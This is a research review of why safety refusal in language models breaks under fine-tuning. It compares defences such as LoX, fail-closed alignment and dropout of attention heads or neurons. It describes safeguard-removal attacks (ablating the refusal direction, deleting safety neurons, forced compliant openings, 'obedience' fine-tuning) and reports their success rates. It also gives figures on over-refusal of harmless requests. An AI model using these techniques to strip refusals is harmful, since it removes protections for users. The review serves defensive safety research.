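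Researchers fine-tuned each model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges, then kept only the part of the resulting update that lay inside the candidate subspace. The share of the update inside the subspace depended only on the subspace's size, and random subspaces of the same size contained just as much. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

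The part of the update inside the candidate subspace had a larger effect than an equal share of the update in random directions. It improved performance on mathematics more after training on mathematics, and it increased harmfulness more after harmful training. The directions in this subspace therefore seem to matter for learning in general.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter harm out of an update. Without filtering, training the three-billion-weight Qwen model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data raised its mathematics score from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. With an intermediate level of filtering, the scores were 65% and 1.69, so the filter removed about two thirds of the improvement in mathematics and somewhat more than half of the added harm.

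This shows that filtering a finished update greatly harms performance, but restrictions during training may do less harm. Li and Kim's models learned their new tasks with most units frozen because training could adjust the remaining ones to compensate. A filter removes part of the update after training has ended, so the rest can no longer adjust.

The third experiment measured how much the strongest directions of two updates have in common:

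overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(a, b)

The matrix A has a columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the strongest directions of the first update. B has b such columns for the second update. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. The result is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

The score needs a baseline, because random subspaces also overlap. In three dimensions, the x–y plane and the x–z plane score 0.5 because they share one of their two directions, which is below the average of 0.67 for two random planes. In 4,096 dimensions, two random 100-dimensional subspaces average only 0.024.

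If safety had its own subspace, the safety and harmful updates should have shared it, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and safety updates were never the closest pair. The strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates or, in the models trained only on safe responses, between the mathematics and safety updates. A version trained with another common alignment method gave the same results.

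These findings are strong evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but the measure could miss a small one. If two 100-dimensional subspaces shared one direction and otherwise overlapped by chance, their score would be about 0.034, compared with 0.024 from chance alone.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations on two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations on mathematics problems. This need not conflict with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. If every harmful prompt produced the activation (10, 1) and every harmless one (10, −1), the overlap between the two groups would be 0.96, but the second number would separate them perfectly. The two studies also measured activations at different points. Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from the tokens just before the response, while Ponkshe and colleagues used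 the last token the model had generated, by which time refusal or compliance was already determined.

### Compact but not separate

Refusal can depend on few components without having a subspace of its own. Suppose, for example, that a model's refusal score is s × e, where s is the strength of a shared component that helps the model understand requests of every kind, and e is the strength of a component used only for refusal. Both start at 1, and the model refuses if the score is above 0.5.

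Deleting the second component stops all refusals and leaves other abilities intact, so a pruning experiment would find a compact, safety-critical part. But freezing that component would not protect refusal. If training on a harmless task lowered s to 0.4, the score would fall to 0.4 and the model would stop refusing. Freezing both components would preserve refusal but could interfere with tasks that need s to change.

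This would explain why Wei and colleagues could isolate a small part whose removal disables refusal, and why Li and Kim got better protection when they also froze shared units. It would also explain Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because any subspace that covered everything refusal depends on would include s, which other tasks also use. Similarly, a single refusal direction may be compact while the weights that produce the signal along it are spread over many layers and serve other purposes too.

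Wei and colleagues suggest making safety-critical regions harder to isolate by integrating them with the regions that general ability depends on. In the example, refusal would then depend on s alone. Nobody could delete refusal without damaging other abilities, but harmless training that changed s would still weaken refusal.

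## What fine-tuning does to refusal

A short period of training on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving much of its general ability in place. Afterwards, the model probably still recognises many harmful requests but no longer refuses them. It is less clear whether this happens because refusal is compactly encoded. Refusal also differs from other abilities in several other ways, and one fairly successful defence strengthens a compact part of refusal without making it more distributed.

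### A hundred harmless examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested a Llama-3.1 model with eight billion weights and a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion, each as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, going through the data five times. With 100 examples in batches of 20, this takes only 25 training steps. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

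| Model and extra safety training | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
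| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Under full fine-tuning, the first 100 examples caused most of the loss of refusal, and increasing the number to 5,000 added little. After 100 examples from Dolly, the other instruction dataset, rates were between 64% and 80%. The type of safety training also made little difference. A Llama version that had learned refusal from pairs of better and worse answers went from 0% to 67%.

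One earlier explanation is that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal because of a few unusual examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful examples. To test this, the researchers trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance. Attack success still reached 53% to 55%, or 62% to 71% with a second ranking method, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Fine-tuning therefore weakens refusal even without the unusual examples, though they can make the damage worse.

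Fine-tuning reduced general ability less than it reduced refusal. The released version of Llama scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the first 100 examples, Llama had lost about 31% of its score above chance and 74% of its refusals, while Qwen had lost 9% and 61%.

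At first, LoRA preserved both abilities much better than full fine-tuning did, but it preserved refusal less well with more data. Li and Kim found that LoRA weakened refusal in Llama-2 more than full fine-tuning did, so LoRA is not reliably safer.

### Sharper curvature near the output

The researchers attribute the collapse to the curvature of refusal. They estimated the Fisher matrix for one weight matrix at a time, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers. In the baseline Llama model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusal and 27.1% for science. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, where the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. A rough count of the important directions gave 8 for refusal and 11 for science, a smaller difference than the percentages suggest.

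Part of the gap may come from the test examples. Refusals resemble one another, so their gradients probably point in similar directions, whereas the answers to 100 science questions have less in common. A fairer comparison would use another behaviour with equally uniform responses.

Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised them, but only near the output. The largest increase was in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that turns a layer's neuron activations into the layer's output. The top eigenvalue there rose 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for science, while the middle layers became even flatter for refusal.

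The paper treats this sharpening as the reason refusal fails so easily. However, the researchers measured it after refusal had collapsed, so it could be a result of the collapse. Measuring both at each of the 25 steps would show which came first.

The measure also depends on how well the model fits the test refusals. In the earlier one-weight model, which refuses with probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), an average over the model's own responses. The researchers instead used gradients for fixed refusals, which gives (1 − p)² in this model. If safety training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, p(1 − p) falls about fivefold and (1 − p)² falls a hundredfold. If p then falls to 0.83, (1 − p)² rises more than elevenfold.

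The test prompts came from the safety-training set, so the safety-trained model probably fit those refusals especially well. But a change in fit alone should affect every layer in roughly the same way, and the middle layers moved in the opposite direction from the last one. The concentration near the output therefore probably reflects a real change in the network, although the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

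### Flat and sharp at the same time

Safety training could flatten curvature overall while leaving it concentrated in a few directions. That would reconcile the flattening with the Alignment Instability Condition in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a few sharply curved directions. For example, if the curvature eigenvalues fell from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, every direction would be a hundred times flatter, but the first would still hold 98% of the total. Springer and colleagues tested only models that already had safety training, so their measurements don't rule this out.

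In the theory, damage is proportional to curvature, other things being equal, so a model with one-hundredth the curvature should lose refusal far more slowly. Yet the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples lost 60 percentage points of refusal after 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 69 for the released version. Perhaps the measurement exaggerated the flattening, as in the one-weight example, or perhaps 25 steps moved the weights beyond the region where the quadratic formula holds. Either way, low curvature on a fixed set of refusals was a poor predictor of whether refusal would last.

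### Recognition without refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* mainly concludes that the network still recognises harm after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token would score highest if the network stopped at that layer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of tokens that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

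The researchers also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one version of a model into another. They gave both versions the same harmful prompt and copied the last layer's activation at the first position of the response. Copying it from the safety-trained version into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance tokens. Copying it in the other direction made the margin negative.

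The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a result near 100% was almost certain unless fine-tuning had changed the output matrix a great deal. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying its activation brings in almost everything the safety-trained model computed, including in earlier layers. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less of the margin, which is better evidence and suggests that the later layers changed the decision. But each copy replaced the activation at only one position, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

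Refusal also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples did the same. At the reported settings, training on those 50 examples takes about 35 steps at one fifth of the original learning rate (which scales the size of each step), yet it undid the effect of 1,250 Alpaca steps on refusal. As in the small networks, fast relearning doesn't show that only the last layers needed repair, because the whole network was free to change.

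A model could also pass the recovery test by refusing everything. General test scores mostly held steady, although one Llama version dropped 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. These tests require short, fixed answers, so they might not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

Even without retraining, starting the response with a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The researchers argue that the opening adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must have survived. But Qi and colleagues found that a similar opening worked just as well in a base model that had never had safety training. An apology may simply make a refusal the most natural continuation. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would show how much the effect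 depends on recognising harm.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. They measured three models' loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the losses before and after was 0.85 to 0.99 for harmful content and −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of data. They also moved the weights of one Llama model along two directions and mapped the loss. By their measure, fine-tuning changed the shape of this map by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. So fine-tuning barely changed which harmful texts the models predicted poorly, but these losses don't measure whether the models recognised the texts as harmful.

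The claim that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning is plausible, and the logit lens results and the fast recovery are the best evidence for it. If so, the damage would resemble the lost readouts in small networks, which are easier to repair than lost features. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the safety-trained model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

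### Where fine-tuning changes the network

Safety training may change different layers than the ones where refusal later fails. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) studied this by fine-tuning separate copies of a Gemma 3 model, which has one billion weights and 26 layers, on refusing harmful requests, school mathematics, logical inference and the use of software tools. He compared activations before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list.

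The changes in activations were compact in an early layer and distributed across more directions in a late one. On the three ordinary tasks, the strongest direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variation in how activations changed at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. For safety training, it accounted for 89% at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22.

Chopra concludes that safety training is unusual because it switched more features on or off in the early layer (30) than in the late layer (10), while the other tasks affected at least as many in the late layer as in the early one. These counts are coarse because the analysis picked out directions of change that switched unusually many features and kept the ten most affected features for each, so the 30 and 10 features come from three directions and one. Overall, however, safety training changed the late layer more. The cosine similarity between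 the old and new feature activations was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22.

Ordinary training also affected features unrelated to its task. Half of the ten features examined at layer 7 after mathematics training were unrelated to any of the model's general skills, and one concerned safety. This is only a hint of how harmless training might affect refusal, because the numbers are small and come from a single small model. Both this study and the Llama experiments are consistent with an early layer that detects harm and a late layer that determines the response, but Chopra's study did not test how refusal is lost.

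### Strengthening refusal without spreading it

If refusal is fragile because it is compact, the obvious remedy is to spread it out. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, did almost the opposite and still protected it. Their method, low-rank extrapolation, needs a copy of the model from before safety training and one from after. If ΔW is the difference between the two copies in one weight matrix, the new matrix is

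W(new) = W(before) + ΔW + α·PₖΔW

Here Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ, where the columns of Uₖ are the output directions of the k largest singular values of ΔW. The last term scales the safety update by 1 + α along these k directions and leaves the other directions unchanged. Suppose ΔW is the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), k is 1 and α is 1.25. The singular values of the update then change from 3 and 1 to 6.75 and 1, so its effective rank falls from 1.75 to 1.47.

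The safety update therefore has a lower rank, but it is still spread across the network because the method changes weight matrices in every layer.

The researchers set k to the smallest number of directions that kept attack success within one percentage point of the safety-trained model's rate. For a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights, safety-trained on 65,600 examples, six directions in each matrix were enough. The table compares attack success after fine-tuning with and without LoX. The "obedience" data consist of ten examples that train the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent.

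| Model and safety training | Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | Obedience | 84% | 42% |
| Llama-2, 22,500 examples | School mathematics | 47% | 13% |
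| Llama-2, 22,500 examples | Alpaca | 69% | 56% |
| Llama-2, 22,500 examples | Obedience | 69% | 81% |
| Mistral, 65,600 examples | Alpaca | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral, 65,600 examples | Obedience | 37% | 3% |

Models treated with LoX learned their new tasks almost as well as untreated ones. Mathematics accuracy in the first Llama-2 model was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data protected refusal better than LoX on Dolly, Alpaca and the obedience data, but left attack success at 57% on the harmful data. Mixing in examples also requires control over the fine-tuning, which LoX does not.

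Perin and colleagues also tried strengthening every direction of the safety update. On the obedience data, attack success was then between 51% and 86%, depending on α, compared with 7% at the best setting when they strengthened only the top 100 directions. Strengthening every direction also made the model produce meaningless text at lower values of α. However, strengthening only a few directions did not always help. With six directions and α at 0.5, attack success rose to 98%, compared with 84% without LoX.

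The researchers explain the protection by mapping attack success across a plane in weight space. One axis is the direction in which LoX moves the weights, and the other is the average direction of fine-tuning. The original model lay in a narrow region of low attack success, and ordinary fine-tuning moved it out. LoX first moved the model into a wider, flat region, where fine-tuning could move it in the same direction without leaving the region.

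Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 0.5, the score starts at 1, and fine-tuning subtracts 0.6. The score falls to 0.4, and the model stops refusing. If LoX first raises the score to 2.25, the same fine-tuning leaves it at 1.65, and the model still refuses. Flatness here means distance from the refusal threshold, which is different from low Fisher curvature.

*AsFT* describes a similar landscape, in which moving the weights along the difference between the unaligned and aligned models preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly made the model unsafe. However, the LoX map covers only one plane in a space with billions of dimensions, so the new region may have nearby edges in other directions.

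Perin and colleagues also propose, less convincingly, that fine-tuning counteracts the main safety directions. They measured the share of the total weight change since before safety training that lay in those directions. In the model with the most safety data, the share in the top ten directions fell from 0.387 to 0.218 after mathematics training. But the share falls whenever training adds a change in other directions, so the same drop would occur if the change in the safety directions stayed intact and the total change became 1.78 times as long.

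LoX had clear limits. In the first Llama-2 model, attack success after training on the obedience data averaged 42%, but the three runs varied widely, at 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX gave no protection against training on mathematics at a high learning rate. After longer training on Dolly, attack success was 33% for the most helpful model with LoX and 60% for the most helpful model without it.

Even before any fine-tuning, the method reduced the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and shortened some refusals to "No" or "None". The Mistral model with 65,600 safety examples produced nonsense unless α was lowered from 1.25 to 0.5.

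LoX shows that refusal can become more durable without being spread over more directions. Spreading might still help, but nobody compared compact and distributed forms with the same total strength. The result supports the finding from small networks that strong features last longer than weak ones, though in LoX the researchers increased the strength deliberately.

### Late learning, little data and rare use

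Models usually learn to refuse near the end of training, from relatively few examples, and further training seldom requires them to refuse. Any of these could make refusal fragile, even if its encoding were distributed.

More safety data seems to help. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success in Llama was 86% with 256 extra safety examples and 60% with 10,000. In Qwen, the figures were 72% and 68%. In the LoX experiments, raising the number of safety examples from 22,500 to 65,600 cut attack success after mathematics training from about half to between 11% and 15%. More examples also mean more training steps and perhaps a stronger encoding, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

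*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes elasticity, a possible reason why fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its state before alignment: the data from its first stage of training far outweigh its alignment data. Some results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* fit this explanation. On the StrongReject test, training on 10,000 extra safety examples raised Llama's rate of successful refusal from 45% to 90%, and training on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it to 47%. But on the main test, the attack success rate rose far above the released model's 6%, so the model lost more than its extra safety training.

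Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the timing of safety training also matters. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The material included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that received this material from the 20% point were the safest under ordinary text generation.

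Introducing safety material earlier was therefore not always better. Models that started sooner were also trained on more of it, although safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Sam and colleagues found that an earlier start made safe and harmful texts easier to separate in the activations, but they did not measure how compactly the models encoded refusal.

The effect of rare use on refusal is harder to assess. Lack of use alone did little harm in Masip and colleagues' toy model, but harmless examples can still push a model away from refusing by teaching it to begin by answering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that the loss of refusal in a given model depended on how far harmless data pushed it in that direction.

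The comparison tasks in the Llama and Qwen experiments only partly control for these differences. The researchers trained copies of the models on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples, after which Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. But the released Llama model scored 92.6% before any of this training, so it had not learned this ability late in training.

Task training raised Qwen's score on a test of knowledge about news articles from 32.1 to 39.4, and Alpaca training then lowered it to 37.9, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Qwen lost more than half its refusals after the same Alpaca training, which suggests that it did not lose them only because it had learned them late. Llama, however, gained only 1.6 points from the news training and then lost 6.4.

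Fine-tuning settings also make a large difference. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model on Dolly and cut attack success from 16.0% to 4.6% by adjusting settings such as batch size and learning rate. The gentler settings kept the model about as useful. Averaging the weights during training lowered attack success further, to about 3%. At a learning rate of 0.00005, which the Llama and Qwen experiments also used for full fine-tuning, attack success rose early and stayed high.

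The choice of data had a similar effect. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attack success reached 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but at most 0.2% after ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset. The starting model encoded refusal the same way each time, so a difference in compactness can't explain these results. Gentle training settings don't always preserve safety, though. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model with weak initial safety lost much of it even at a learning rate of 0.00002.

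None of these studies varies compactness while keeping the other conditions the same. An experiment could do this by training two copies of one model on the same safety examples for the same number of steps, with an added penalty that concentrates refusal in one copy and spreads it in the other. The copies would need equal refusal rates and equally strong refusal signals before both went through the same fine-tuning.

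The researchers could also teach each copy a harmless behaviour that is just as rare as refusal, at the same stage and with the same number of examples. If the compact copy lost more of its refusals, compactness would be the likely cause. Late learning, little data or rare use would be a better explanation if both copies lost refusal and the harmless behaviour at similar rates.

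## Training models to spread refusal across many components

Several research groups have trained models to keep refusing harmful requests when part of the network is disabled. They identify what refusal currently depends on, disable it during training, and train the model to refuse anyway, so it has to learn another way to refuse. The resulting models withstand jailbreak prompts and the deletion of components much better than the originals, but whether their refusal would survive later fine-tuning remains largely untested.

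### Fail-closed alignment, step by step

A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, like a lock that stays shut in a power cut. Coalson and Hong applied the idea to refusal with a procedure that repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction in the activations that controls refusal in the current model. They used Wollschläger and colleagues' method for this.
2. Build a projection that removes this direction and all the earlier ones from an activation vector h. The formula is h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far.
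3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while the projection acts at every layer and every token.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 1) and the model initially reads refusal from the first number. The first round trains the model on (0, 4, 1), so it has to use one of the other numbers. If it learns to use the second, the next round trains it on (0, 0, 1).

The training loss has two parts:

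loss = −log p(refusal, with the directions removed) + λ × KL(original model ‖ current model)

The first part covers harmful requests and is small only if the model refuses with the directions removed. The second covers harmless requests, with nothing removed, and penalises any change from the original model's answers, which prevents the model from learning to refuse everything. A Gemma model with two billion weights answered 40.8% of harmless requests with λ at 0 and 94.5% with λ at 2. The main experiments used a λ of 1.

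The researchers trained on 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that look dangerous. The original models wrote nearly all the responses, so that training would not also teach a new style.

They then tested five models, with 2 to 14 billion weights, against six kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate was 28.4% for the original models and 1.6% after fail-closed training. The closest competitor, latent adversarial training, reached 2.1%, a difference from fail-closed training that was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). At each training step, latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations that produce harmful answers, then trains the model to resist them.

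However, fail-closed models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% after latent adversarial training. Their general test scores fell by less than one point. The main drawback was that they refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On 50 such requests, the average share answered fell from 92% to 80%, and Llama-2's share fell from 72% to 46%.

DeepRefusal, an earlier method, computes a single refusal direction once, before training, then disables it at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model trains. It also trains the model to refuse even after its response has begun to comply. In Coalson and Hong's tests, attacks on DeepRefusal models succeeded about 3% of the time on average, but the models answered only 60% of harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusal also depended more on one direction than it did with fail-closed alignment. When the researchers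 removed refusal directions found by two standard methods, one at a time, attack success averaged 12% for DeepRefusal and 2.5% for fail-closed alignment.

### How many pathways the training created

In an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, removing all ten learned directions at once raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a variant with only the newest direction disabled in each round, and removing its ten directions raised attack success to 97%. Several of the variant's directions could cause refusal when added to the activations, but the model had no working mechanism for refusal outside those ten.

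The last round of training had already required the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, so the test that produced the 1% figure largely repeats the training condition. The result shows that the model has at least one route to refusal outside those directions, but it is not evidence of ten separate backups.

Other measurements suggest that fewer than ten of the directions work as pathways. The researchers added the directions one at a time to the model's activations on harmless requests. Three made the model refuse more than 90% of the requests, and five made it refuse more than 20%. The last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests. The researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model a nonlinear form of refusal, which a search for directions would miss.

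The five active directions were not fully independent either, since a single prompt could evidently weaken all five at once. Jailbreaks weakened them by 10% to 58%. One kind of attack weakened all five by 10% to 15%, while two others weakened the first two by more than half and the remaining three by 25% to 45%. No attack fully suppressed all five, which was enough to preserve refusal in most cases.

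The researchers also deleted neurons that mattered for refusal but not for general ability, following Wei and colleagues' procedure. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. After fail-closed training, models that reached that rate lost about 19%. This could mean that refusal now has backups among the neurons, as the researchers conclude, or that it shares more neurons with general ability, so deleting them damages both. Backups might protect refusal during later training, but if the neurons are shared, any harmless task that changes them could also weaken refusal.

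Spreading refusal over more directions did not always make it less dependent on the first few tokens of a response. When the researchers forced responses to begin with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, average attack success was 49.6% for the original models and 21.7% for the fail-closed ones. The fail-closed versions of the two Gemma models and the Qwen model stayed at or below 5.5%. But the fail-closed Llama-3 model, which had withstood the removal of all ten directions, gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.

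### Random dropout of attention heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spread refusal over attention heads instead. To find the heads that matter for a given request, they measured how much each head's output adds to the refusal direction. Most of the top-ranked heads were in the middle and upper layers. A Llama-3 model began to give detailed harmful answers when they switched off 50 of its 1,024 heads.

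Their training method switches off heads at random rather than targeting these heads. During training on 256 harmful requests, it switches off each head in every layer with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the rest to keep the average signal the same. It leaves all heads on for harmless requests. If refusal depended on eight heads, all eight would be off together on only one step in 256. The model is therefore mostly trained to refuse with about half of its usual heads missing, whereas fail-closed training removes every known direction each time.

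The original models gave harmful answers to 38% to 100% of requests under four jailbreaks. After training, the rates were at most 2% for three models and 0.7% to 21% for the fourth, Qwen-2. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose or fell by less than three percentage points. Most general test scores fell, by at most 2.5 points.

Harmful answers also increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues switched off the most important heads. They stopped at 200 heads, about 20% of the total in most of their models, because the models became incoherent around that point. This is well below the 50% switched off in training. If protection fails only beyond the share switched off in training, as it did in Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers, these tests stopped too early to show it.

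### Distributing refusal over neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, combined targeted and random disabling in a method called distributed safety alignment. They scored each neuron in the feedforward layers by how much switching it off should increase the refusal loss L:

score = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

If the neuron's activation a is 2 and the derivative is −0.3, switching the neuron off should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. If the derivative is +0.3, switching it off should lower the loss, and the score is zero.

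The method keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons switched off throughout training and randomly switches off 15% of the others, choosing a new set for each token. This random switching is meant to stop refusal from concentrating in another small group of neurons. Training changes only the feedforward layers and uses ordinary reasoning problems as well as refusals.

Under the strongest of three neuron-deletion attacks, the original Qwen2.5-7B model gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, and the trained model gave harmful answers to nine. The trained model also kept refusing after the researchers twice found and deleted the neurons that refusal then depended on most. It still answered all the harmless test requests after the deletion, so it was not simply refusing everything. The published tests do not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely.

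General test scores rose slightly, with school mathematics up from 73.6% to 80.7%. The gain probably comes from the reasoning problems in the training data, since a comparison model with ordinary safety training reached 78.0%. The method did much worse on LLaVA, a model that also accepts images. LLaVA still gave harmful answers to 182 of 313 unsafe images, even with no neurons deleted.

The same Qwen model had almost no protection against removal of its refusal direction. That attack succeeded on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 for the original model. Refusal was now spread across many neurons but was still compact in terms of directions, presumably because many of those neurons fed the same direction. In a Llama model with three billion weights, however, the same training cut the attack's successes from 133 to 17.

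SafeNeuron, which both Xie and colleagues and the NeuronGuard study used for comparison, freezes safety-critical neurons instead of disabling them. It then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers so that other neurons might learn to refuse too. After this training, the strongest deletion attack on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded on 183 of 313 requests, probably because the frozen neurons stay active during training. If they already produce a refusal, the loss is low and the rest of the network learns little.

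### Spreading refusal during a customer's fine-tuning

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, built the recipe into fine-tuning on a new task. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, then marked the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights as safety-critical. At each step, the model minimised the sum of four losses:

- the ordinary loss on the new task;
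- a refusal loss on harmful requests, with the whole network active;
- the same refusal loss with the safety-critical neurons switched off;
- the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without those neurons.

The researchers retrained the classifiers every 200 steps because refusal moves to other neurons as training continues. A neuron-deletion attack succeeded 29% of the time when training used a fixed list of neurons, and 4% of the time when the list was updated.

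The task and safety gradients often point in opposing directions, in which case the method picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other. For example, if it picks a task gradient of (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), the corrected task gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to the safety gradient.

In three models with seven or eight billion weights, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, deleting neurons succeeded 81% to 89% of the time without the defence and 2% to 4% with it. Jailbreak prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time. An attacker who knew the method and found and deleted safety neurons five times in a row succeeded only 9% of the time.

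Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on the sentiment task, and on school mathematics by two points in one model and seven in another. Switching off 25% of the neurons instead of 5% eliminated successful attacks but lowered sentiment accuracy from 92% to 84%. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests. This omission matters because the method uses its harmless requests only to train the classifiers, and none of the safety losses penalises refusing them.

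### Spreading or extra safety training?

All these methods also train the model more on refusing, which could explain some of their success. Three of the studies compare their method with similar training that spreads refusal less or not at all. The table shows attack success rates.

| Study and test | Before | Similar training with less or no spreading | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong, Gemma-2-2B, four jailbreaks | 55% | roughly 6–9% | 1–2% |
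| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, five jailbreaks | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, neuron deletion | 89% | 7–12% | 3% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, neuron deletion | 89% | 71% | 4% |

The studies used different training methods as baselines. Coalson and Hong disabled one direction at a time. Xie and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, as well as versions of their method with only the targeted or only the random disabling. Gao and colleagues used refusal training with nothing disabled.

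The simpler training achieved most of the improvement against jailbreak prompts. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, also came close to fail-closed training in three of the five models Coalson and Hong tested, without disabling any components. It reduced average attack success in those three to between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with 0.5% to 1.1% for fail-closed training. But after training with Qi and colleagues' method, the three models answered only 26% to 40% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 46% to 92% after fail-closed training. The penalty for changing harmless answers may explain fail-closed training's advantage on harmless requests better than spreading refusal does.

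In a larger Gemma model, one jailbreak was as successful after training with Qi and colleagues' method as before, at 82%. The jailbreak weakened the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that direction while the model wrote its answer reduced the jailbreak's success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length gave a rate of 80%. Refusal in this model evidently still depended on one direction after the extra refusal training.

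The two experiments gave different results for neuron deletion. In the Qwen experiment, ordinary fine-tuning and the partial methods achieved about 90% or more of the full reduction. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, refusal training alone achieved about a fifth of it, so another part of the method must have provided most of the protection.

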